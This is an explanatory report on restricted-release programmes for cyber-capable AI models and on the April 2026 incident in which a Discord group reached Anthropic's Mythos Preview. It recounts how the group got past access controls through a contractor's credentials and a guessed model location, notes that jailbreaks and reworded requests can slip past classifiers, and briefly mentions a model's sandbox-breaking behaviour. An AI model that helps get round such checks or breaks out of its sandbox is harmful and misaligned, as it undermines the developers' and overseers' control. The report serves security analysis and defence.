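# Limited-release programmes for frontier AI models and the threat from state-sponsored adversaries

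## What limited-release programmes are and whom they are meant to keep out

In a limited-release programme, an AI developer gives a model, or its least restricted version, only to organisations or people it has selected. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran such programmes for the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws. A bank can use such a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but an intruder can use it to find and exploit the same flaws. The developers hope that choosing who gets the model first will give defenders time to repair flaws before intruders exploit them.

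Limited-release programmes are meant to keep out curious amateurs, criminals after money, and state-sponsored adversaries. State-sponsored adversaries are the most capable of these. The term covers intelligence services, military units, and groups that a government directs, pays or shelters.

### Using a model without holding it

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model, retrain it and remove its restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and sell access over the internet. Customers log in to send requests and receive the model's answers, so the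 developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account.

Two kinds of protection build on this. Perimeter controls restrict who gets in, through accounts, passwords and other credentials, partner lists, and limits on which networks may connect. Safeguards restrict what someone who is already in can get from the model. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers scan the traffic and block requests the model might otherwise answer. A jailbreak is a way of defeating safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one.

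Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Someone with ordinary access to the model collects a large number of its answers and trains a second model on them.

### Earlier attempts at holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, immediately, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This method is still called staged release. The developer opens a model to wider groups in steps, with time between them to find and reduce risks. For GPT-2, each step released a larger version of the model. OpenAI gave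 a few research organisations the larger versions early, but each public release went to everybody at once, and OpenAI could not reverse it because the weights were then public.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative: developers would let people use a model without handing it over, and would control what they may do with it and how far they can alter or copy it. The programmes of 2026 combine the two ideas. Nobody outside the developer receives the weights, and access widens in stages from a small trusted group to larger ones.

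### Why a state would want such a model

AI models quickly gained the cyber capabilities that prompted these programmes. One common measure is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models' scores on these exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not released. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software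 that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault.

Those are a developer's claims about its own product. A more independent measure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished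 a second test environment, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it network access at the outset. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. The Institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

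Some people thought the alarm was overdone. In June Epoch AI, a research organisation, set out their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique. It is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, because OpenAI runs its models behind safeguards, and we can infer little about an unrestricted model from a few quiet weeks with a safeguarded one.

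A state already employs a limited number of people who can do 20 hours of skilled intrusion work, but a model can run many such jobs at once. The vulnerabilities the model finds may be worth even more to the state. A flaw unknown to the software's maker remains exploitable until someone finds and patches it, so an intelligence service that had the model for a few weeks could collect vulnerabilities to exploit after it lost access.

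### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made Mythos Preview available on 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing, whose stated purpose is to secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. The launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They were to use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, and to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It gave a further $4 million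 to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

Published membership figures disagree because they count different things. The launch announcement lists twelve names, Anthropic and eleven outside partners, and adds "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software. Together these make up the "roughly 50 initial partners" in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 2 June announcement that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The total of about 200 is the sum of the two groups, and it includes newcomers that still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gave "more than 40" companies at launch, which is close to the number of additional organisations alone.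 TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) said the preview had gone to about 150 organisations since April, which looks like the June intake without the first fifty. All of these figures count organisations, and a single member, such as a bank or a cloud company, may have many employees with access.

In June the programme admitted power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. If press reports are right, the access list had already failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which reached the model within days of its launch.

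CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure is Anthropic's own and comes from a survey of only some of the partners, so the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Verified vulnerabilities still have to be repaired, and Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the model found.

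### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards. When a Fable user asks for something in a sensitive area, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applies to certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, and to requests that look like distillation. Anthropic had tuned the filters cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5, which it deployed through Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. The same month,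 the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both versions.

The public had no access to Mythos Preview. Every paying Fable 5 customer, however, uses the same weights as the selected partners, and classifiers restrict that customer's access to the model's hacking skills. A jailbreak therefore matters more than it did in April, because a request that gets past Fable's classifiers reaches a Mythos-class model.

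A test in the autumn shows how much safeguards alone can change what users can do with a model. Anthropic gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten challenges, each requiring it to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each and the same weights throughout. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Under the safeguards for ordinary customers, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the lightest set of permissions for approved defenders, they stopped 46 at some point and 4 succeeded. Under the permissions for professional attack testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test used a fixed set of challenges, though, and someone who reworded a request fifty times to get it through would be harder for the filters to stop.

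Anthropic added a third way of sharing Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch or a security alert. The company therefore began to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanning tool where customers see findings and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model.

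On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. The merged programme has three tiers. All of them include Mythos models, and the Glasswing members moved into the highest. These are the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
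|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, each reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 |

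The same arrangement applied to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November as one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations apply for Mythos through the verification programme, and business customers outside it can run Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. The scheme began in April with about fifty hand-picked organisations, and by the end of the year independent researchers on an ordinary paid plan could apply.

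### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's programme started earlier and was broader from the outset. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, announced a scheme that loosens restrictions for users who have verified their identity, along with $10 million in credits for defensive work. OpenAI explained that the same request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Filters strict enough to stop the attacker had been obstructing the owner, so the scheme considers the user's identity as well as the request.

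In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer defensive tasks from vetted users, along with a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May in a limited preview. The same month OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence initiative, and in August it added two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with guardrails adjusted for defensive work, according to The Hacker News (2026). Daybreak Red provides models specially trained to find vulnerabilities and prove that an exploit works, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

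OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in stages. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. It kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of "alpha testers", with Daybreak Blue members next in line. Fortune (2026) reported that the alpha testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

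The latest addition is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers and also rates as critical. In one OpenAI test of remote exploitation, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue permissions refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Daybreak members therefore have very different levels of access. OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in the programme, but some researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

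### Three aims

Both companies argue that limited release gives defenders time. Anthropic wrote in August that Glasswing gave them "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise describes getting the technology to trusted defenders before attackers use it at scale. Neither company expects the window to stay open. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The companies also have a commercial interest in the arrangement. OpenAI, for example, regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. This interest is a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own announcements, though it does not make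 their argument wrong.

The case combines three distinct aims. One is to stop casual misuse, in which a customer with no special skill asks a chatbot to break into something. Fable's filters and OpenAI's identity checks serve this aim directly and can work well even if a few people get past them.

The head start is the time during which defenders have a capability that a given adversary lacks. Its value depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws defenders repair in that time. A leak to one adversary ends the head start against that adversary but not against the others.

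The third aim is to deny the model to states. Developers state this aim less plainly than the other two. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and warned that such capabilities without safeguards could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies". It did not claim then that the partner list would keep an intelligence service out. A single breach also damages this aim more than the other two. If a foreign service obtains one working login at one partner, casual misusers are still locked out and most attackers still lack the model, but that service can use it until somebody notices.

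The aims also conflict over how large the programme should be. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced capabilities. Access that wide is right for the head start, because a hospital without the model cannot use it to find its own flaws. But each new member also adds employees, contractors and passwords through which a state might get in.

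## How access is granted and checked, and how outsiders got in in April 2026

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company wants Claude Mythos 5.2 to confirm that attackers could exploit a flaw in the company's control software. Anthropic must first approve the company, and the company must accept a contract. Someone at the company must prove their identity, the engineer must log in, and a rule on the servers must allow her account to use that model. Her request may travel through a cloud provider's systems. Filters examine the request and the answer, both are usually logged, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees abuse. Several parties share this work, and most of the checks depend on another party doing its part.

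The public record of these checks is uneven. Anthropic has published detailed conditions for its Cyber Verification Program since October 2026, and OpenAI has published contract terms for Trusted Access for Cyber. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it named the partners and stated the purpose, the price and the cloud services through which members could reach the model. The announcement does not cover checks on individual users, logging, revocation, or the contractors who work on Anthropic's own models. We cannot infer from the later rules which controls existed when outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

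### Approving the organisation

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself, looking for companies that build or maintain critical software. When it enlarged the project in June, it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The harm that a flaw in a partner's software could do is a sensible basis for choosing whom to help first, but it is little guide to how well the partner guards its logins. The June announcement did not set out the security requirements these partners had to meet.

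Organisations now apply for access, and Anthropic lists the considerations that can lead it to refuse. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's work is defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the highest tier, without new approval for current models, so the organisations with the widest permissions include those whose original vetting is the least publicly documented.

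Higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's own attack testers for proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate under a recognised standard, and for evidence of skill, such as professional qualifications or published research. A testing firm can instead cite a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. In two days, Anthropic can check registers and documents but can hardly learn much about the people who will use the model.

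OpenAI also reviews each request. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. A paid contract does not guarantee access to the specialised cyber model.

OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of its application form, includes in English the full terms that bind an approved customer. The customer warrants that its answers are true and may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need. It may not share or sell that access without written consent. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use of its credentials. It must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI that arise from use in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

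A company with assets to lose has good reason to take such terms seriously. An employee who has decided to break them is harder to deter, and OpenAI depends on the employer to notice. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's current form, states that the company's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The Glasswing announcement contains no comparable contract, so outsiders cannot tell what Glasswing's members promised.

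### Identifying the people

To verify an individual, Anthropic requires an original government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic partners with an outside company, Persona Identities, for these checks. OpenAI may compare a business's documents with registration or tax records, and it lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

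At a large company, however, the person who submits the application passes this check, and the engineer who later uses the model may never show Anthropic a document. Her company's administrator can add her without a new application, although in the two higher tiers only members of the team named in the original application qualify. For an in-house attack-testing team, Anthropic asks for the team's name, leader and approximate headcount, but not a list of its members. The organisation also declares that it carries out background checks, so Anthropic relies on the employer to know its own staff.

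OpenAI's contract mentions "specific end user IDs approved by OpenAI", so the company can tie permission to particular accounts. But according to its help page, the customer selects the appropriate employees and sets up a workspace for them. The published terms do not specify what OpenAI checks about an employee before approving their user ID.

A stolen password is enough to enter an account with no other protection, so both developers require further proof of identity. Programs often connect with an API key instead, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic allowed customers in its Defense Access tier to use keys that expire within seven days, but set 15 December 2026 as the cutoff. From then on, the tier also requires phishing-resistant authentication, which is designed to stop a fake login page from capturing anything useful. In the two higher tiers, customers on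 Anthropic's developer console must already turn API keys off.

Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic login held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one can still use ChatGPT but lose their special access. A passkey makes it much harder for a stranger to take over an account remotely, but it doesn't prevent a member from logging in and letting someone else use the account.

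### Linking an account to a model

Logging in establishes who a user is (authentication), but a separate check should determine which models that person may use (authorisation). On Anthropic's console, an administrator puts the approved users in a workspace, a separate area within the organisation's account, and turns on the programme there. The default workspace is excluded so that colleagues don't get access by accident. If an organisation in a higher tier exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users. On Anthropic's Team plan, by contrast, approval covers every user.

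This control works only if the servers apply it to every model and every route by which a request can arrive. If they check only that an account is valid, a user who discovers a hidden model's name or address may be able to use the model. Names and addresses are hard to keep secret because developers tend to follow a consistent format, which many people need to know.

Glasswing members could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the current programme, the customer links its cloud account to its Anthropic account, so whoever controls the cloud account's permissions also controls access to the model. The routes differ in what the developer can monitor. Anthropic normally requires that humans be able to review automated safety alerts, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this, so for now Anthropic admits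 only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. OpenAI uses a separate service agreement for customers who come through Bedrock.

Contractors who help to build or test a model get access differently from customers. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models. The vendors' staff use the models because Anthropic hired their firm, and they do not go through the customer application process. Anthropic is stricter with a customer's contractors and wants any outside testing firm that a customer relies on to apply in its own right. Neither company's customer terms explain how it checks the people who work for its own vendors.

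### Monitoring use and withdrawing access

Filters are the first check on what a user does with the model, and they were least developed when Mythos Preview appeared. In April Anthropic wrote that it still needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and in June that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. Preventing misuse in April therefore depended mainly on the perimeter controls. Filters also respond mainly to what a request contains, so if an approved tester may ask for a working exploit, someone else using the tester's session can ask for one too.

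Logs can record who used which model, when, and for what. The Cyber Verification Program requires Anthropic to retain customers' data to look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt and can operate with zero data retention. Banks and others with confidential code have reason to want this. Anthropic has proposed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organisations will be able to keep the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI does not automatically give zero retention to approved Trusted Access members.

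Monitoring for misuse works best when an intruder does something harmful. If an intruder only asks for help with a spreadsheet, the record looks innocent. To catch them, someone has to check the account, the device and the model against a list of who should be using what.

OpenAI may suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Cutting off access stops further use once somebody has recognised the problem, but an intruder keeps any answers already saved, which in this case might include descriptions of unpatched vulnerabilities. OpenAI's terms require customers to report a suspected intrusion immediately but set no deadline for OpenAI to respond.

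### The access reported on 21 April

A private group gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and was still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

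The members belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord where people hunt for information about unreleased AI models. According to extracts from Bloomberg's article in a Slashdot post of the same title, people in the channel used bots to search unsecured websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, for details that AI companies had left publicly visible.

The group got into Mythos by using the access of a person who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and by making an educated guess about where the new model was located online. The person had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them through a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group based its guess on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their systems.

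According to this version of events, the Mercor data helped the group find the model, but an outsider who knew only the naming format would still have needed a valid account to get in. The contractor had one but apparently needed the guess to find Mythos, which suggests that nobody had assigned that person to evaluate it.

Fortune learned of Mythos before the launch because Anthropic had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). People who collect such leaks therefore had reason to look for it on 7 April.

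Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. The group had avoided cybersecurity requests and tried tasks such as building simple websites, hoping Anthropic would not notice. The source also said the group had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its vendor environments (the systems of an outside contractor). CBS News reported that the company had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm when the access began, how the group found the model, what it asked for, or whether it reached other models.

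Screenshots and a live demonstration are good evidence that the group could use Mythos when it spoke to Bloomberg, but they cannot show that nobody in the group made a dangerous request. People who have entered a system without permission have a reason to describe what they did as harmless. If the claim about other unreleased models is true, the fault probably lay in how the vendor's access worked in general, rather than in a mistake made while rushing to launch one model.

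Other outlets retold Bloomberg's account with differences that matter for working out what went wrong. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the contractor's "access credentials", which suggests that several people shared one login. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* refers instead to one person's permission to evaluate models and doesn't explain how the others took part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker gave colleagues access to the model, whereas Bloomberg's extracts describe fellow members of a Discord channel.

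Accounts of the guess also differ. The Next Web describes it as a guess at a web address, based on familiarity with Anthropic's conventions, and does not mention Mercor. A commentator quoted by Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If that is right, the users sent an ordinary request from a valid account with a different model name in it, and the servers accepted it. A hidden web address would instead suggest a separate access point with weak checks of its own. Bloomberg's phrase, the model's "online location", fits both versions. All these articles draw on Bloomberg, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

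Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation since then. The October rules for customers are strict about devices, accounts and login methods, but readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic changed anything for its vendors.

### Which checks failed

Assuming that Bloomberg's account is broadly correct, the nine steps fared as follows.

| Step | What happened in April |
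|---|---|
| Selection of organisations | The group bypassed the partner list by coming through a vendor |
| Contract | The contractor very probably broke a duty of confidentiality, but the terms are not public |
| Identity check | The contractor had legitimate access; nobody is known to have checked the others |
| Credentials | A valid account or permission was enough |
| Rule tying account to model | Missing, or broad enough to include Mythos |
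| Vendor's systems | They let outsiders reach the model, but Anthropic found no spread beyond them |
| Filters | Harmless requests gave them nothing to block |
| Logging | No public sign that it raised an alarm |
| Revocation | The group reportedly still had access on 21 April |

The clearest gap is the lack of a rule tying each account to specific models. A contractor needs access to some unreleased models, and those models have to run somewhere the contractor can reach, but the same account does not need to open every other model. If the servers had checked each vendor account against a list of its assigned models, a correct guess at another model's location would have produced only an error message. Putting previews on separate infrastructure would have had a similar effect.

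The Next Web attributes the episode as much to the vendor's poor security as to Anthropic's failure to govern its model. The vendor does seem to have let a whole group use one worker's access. But a vendor can expose only the models that the developer makes reachable from the vendor's systems, and Anthropic made Mythos reachable, whether by choice or by oversight. Anthropic also had the most reason to check, because it had publicly warned that same day how dangerous the model could be.

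David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, blamed the size of the programme. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His argument is sound in general, since each additional user might share a login, but it fits this case less well because the reported route ran through a vendor working for Anthropic. A shorter list of partners would have left that route open. Lindner also concluded that China must have got in, but access by one group of hobbyists cannot establish that.

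There are no reports that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still end the access by closing the account or correcting the permissions. If Anthropic's first findings were right, the group also stayed within the vendor's environment and did not reach Anthropic's internal systems.

### Why two weeks passed

The episode became public on 21 April because people who knew about it talked to a journalist. There is no public evidence that an alarm at Anthropic or the vendor exposed the group. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it learned of the access, or at least of its extent, from outside. If it did notice earlier and kept quiet, the group's continued access is hard to explain, unless Anthropic was deliberately watching it.

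The group was harder to detect because it used an account that belonged in the vendor environment, and people who evaluate models send all sorts of requests, including requests for simple websites. A system that searched only for hacking would have found nothing. But if Mythos was outside the contractor's assignment, even one request to it should have been suspicious, whatever its content, and the logs of the servers running the model could have revealed it on the first day. A decoy model name that no honest user had reason to try, which is a form of canary token, might have caught the guessing even earlier.

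Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, argued in the firm's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) that the failure to detect the group made the restriction look more like a response to limited computing capacity than a security measure. If Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, he said, operating it without world-class anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible". His criticism of the monitoring is fair if Anthropic did miss the group. His case for doubting the model's danger is weaker, because companies often protect valuable things badly, and the AI Security Institute's tests had independently shown that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

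The two-week figure also covers only the time until Bloomberg's report. The group was still using the model then, and nobody outside Anthropic and the vendor knows when those companies closed the route. It is unclear from the public record when anyone would have found the group if its members had kept their access secret.

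## What a state can do that a group of hobbyists cannot

Two days after Bloomberg's report on the Mythos access, David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" had reached the model, then "it's already been breached by China". Intelligence services have more money, skill and patience than a group of enthusiasts, so access controls that let the enthusiasts through would hardly have stopped a service that wanted to get in.

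The April access shows that a way in existed for about two weeks, but Lindner's conclusion also requires that China could have used that route or a similar one, wanted to, and did. There is good reason to believe that China had the ability and the interest, but much less evidence that it got in.

### Comparing the attackers

To compare attackers, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted hacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same tiers.

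| Tier | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
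| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with a state's resources behind them | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Besides having a bigger budget, a state can give its hackers legal cover, intercept communications inside its territory and combine hacking with human spying and physical break-ins. It also builds up a stock of tools and undisclosed software flaws that it can reuse. RAND points out that estimates of what an attack would cost from scratch are therefore misleading for states, which have already paid most of that cost. It also estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

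Each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it, which supports the premise of Lindner's argument. But the Discord group does not fit neatly at the bottom of the scale, because although its skill and budget may have been those of OC1, it had a contractor's working access, and RAND puts insiders in OC3. A foreign service that knew no such contractor would have had to find one and then recruit or hack that person, which it could probably have done given time. The group did not need to, because according to Quiroz-Gutierrez the contractor was a member.

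The Chinese government has publicly shown interest in these models. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen treated them as a danger to Chinese infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Given that worry, he would presumably like his own people to examine the models, though his article does not show that they had.

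A service may also have reasons to hold back. An operation against a well-defended American company can expose a source or a hacking method that the service would rather save for something else. If it uses Mythos through a stolen account, it also sends every request to servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, where logs may reveal what it is working on. Some states will think the model is worth these risks, and others may prefer to wait a few months for a comparable model without them.

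The Discord group's easy entry suggests that an intelligence service that tried to get in would have had a good chance. Bloomberg could have written the same story whether or not Chinese intelligence was also inside, so the story isn't evidence either way. The lack of any announced state intrusion is also only weak evidence that none happened. Anthropic apparently learned about the hobbyists because people talked to a journalist, which spies are less likely to do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

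### The arithmetic of a growing list

We can put Lindner's complaint about the size of the programme in numbers. Let p be the probability that a given attacker manages to use the model through any one member organisation within a year. That member stays secure with probability 1 − p. If what happens at one member has no bearing on the others, all n members stay secure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the attacker gets in somewhere with probability

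1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody outside the programmes knows p, and it would differ between attackers, so the values below are only illustrative. The two list sizes are roughly those of Glasswing at launch and after the June expansion.

| Chance per member (p) | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

With p at 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success passes one half at 69 members. Running the programme for longer raises that chance just as adding members does. If each of 50 members runs a 1% risk every three months, the attacker has 200 chances over a year, and the chance of at least one success is again 87%. RAND's own estimates describe a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts make it more likely that one succeeds.

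It matters, though, whether p measures a breach of a member's network or access to the model. An intruder who can read a bank's email still has to reach one of the few people with permission to use Mythos, get past the login, and avoid notice for long enough to do something useful. Hardware-backed logins and limits on the number of users make these steps harder, which can make up for a longer list of members. For example, 200 members at 0.1% each are a smaller risk than 50 members at 1% each.

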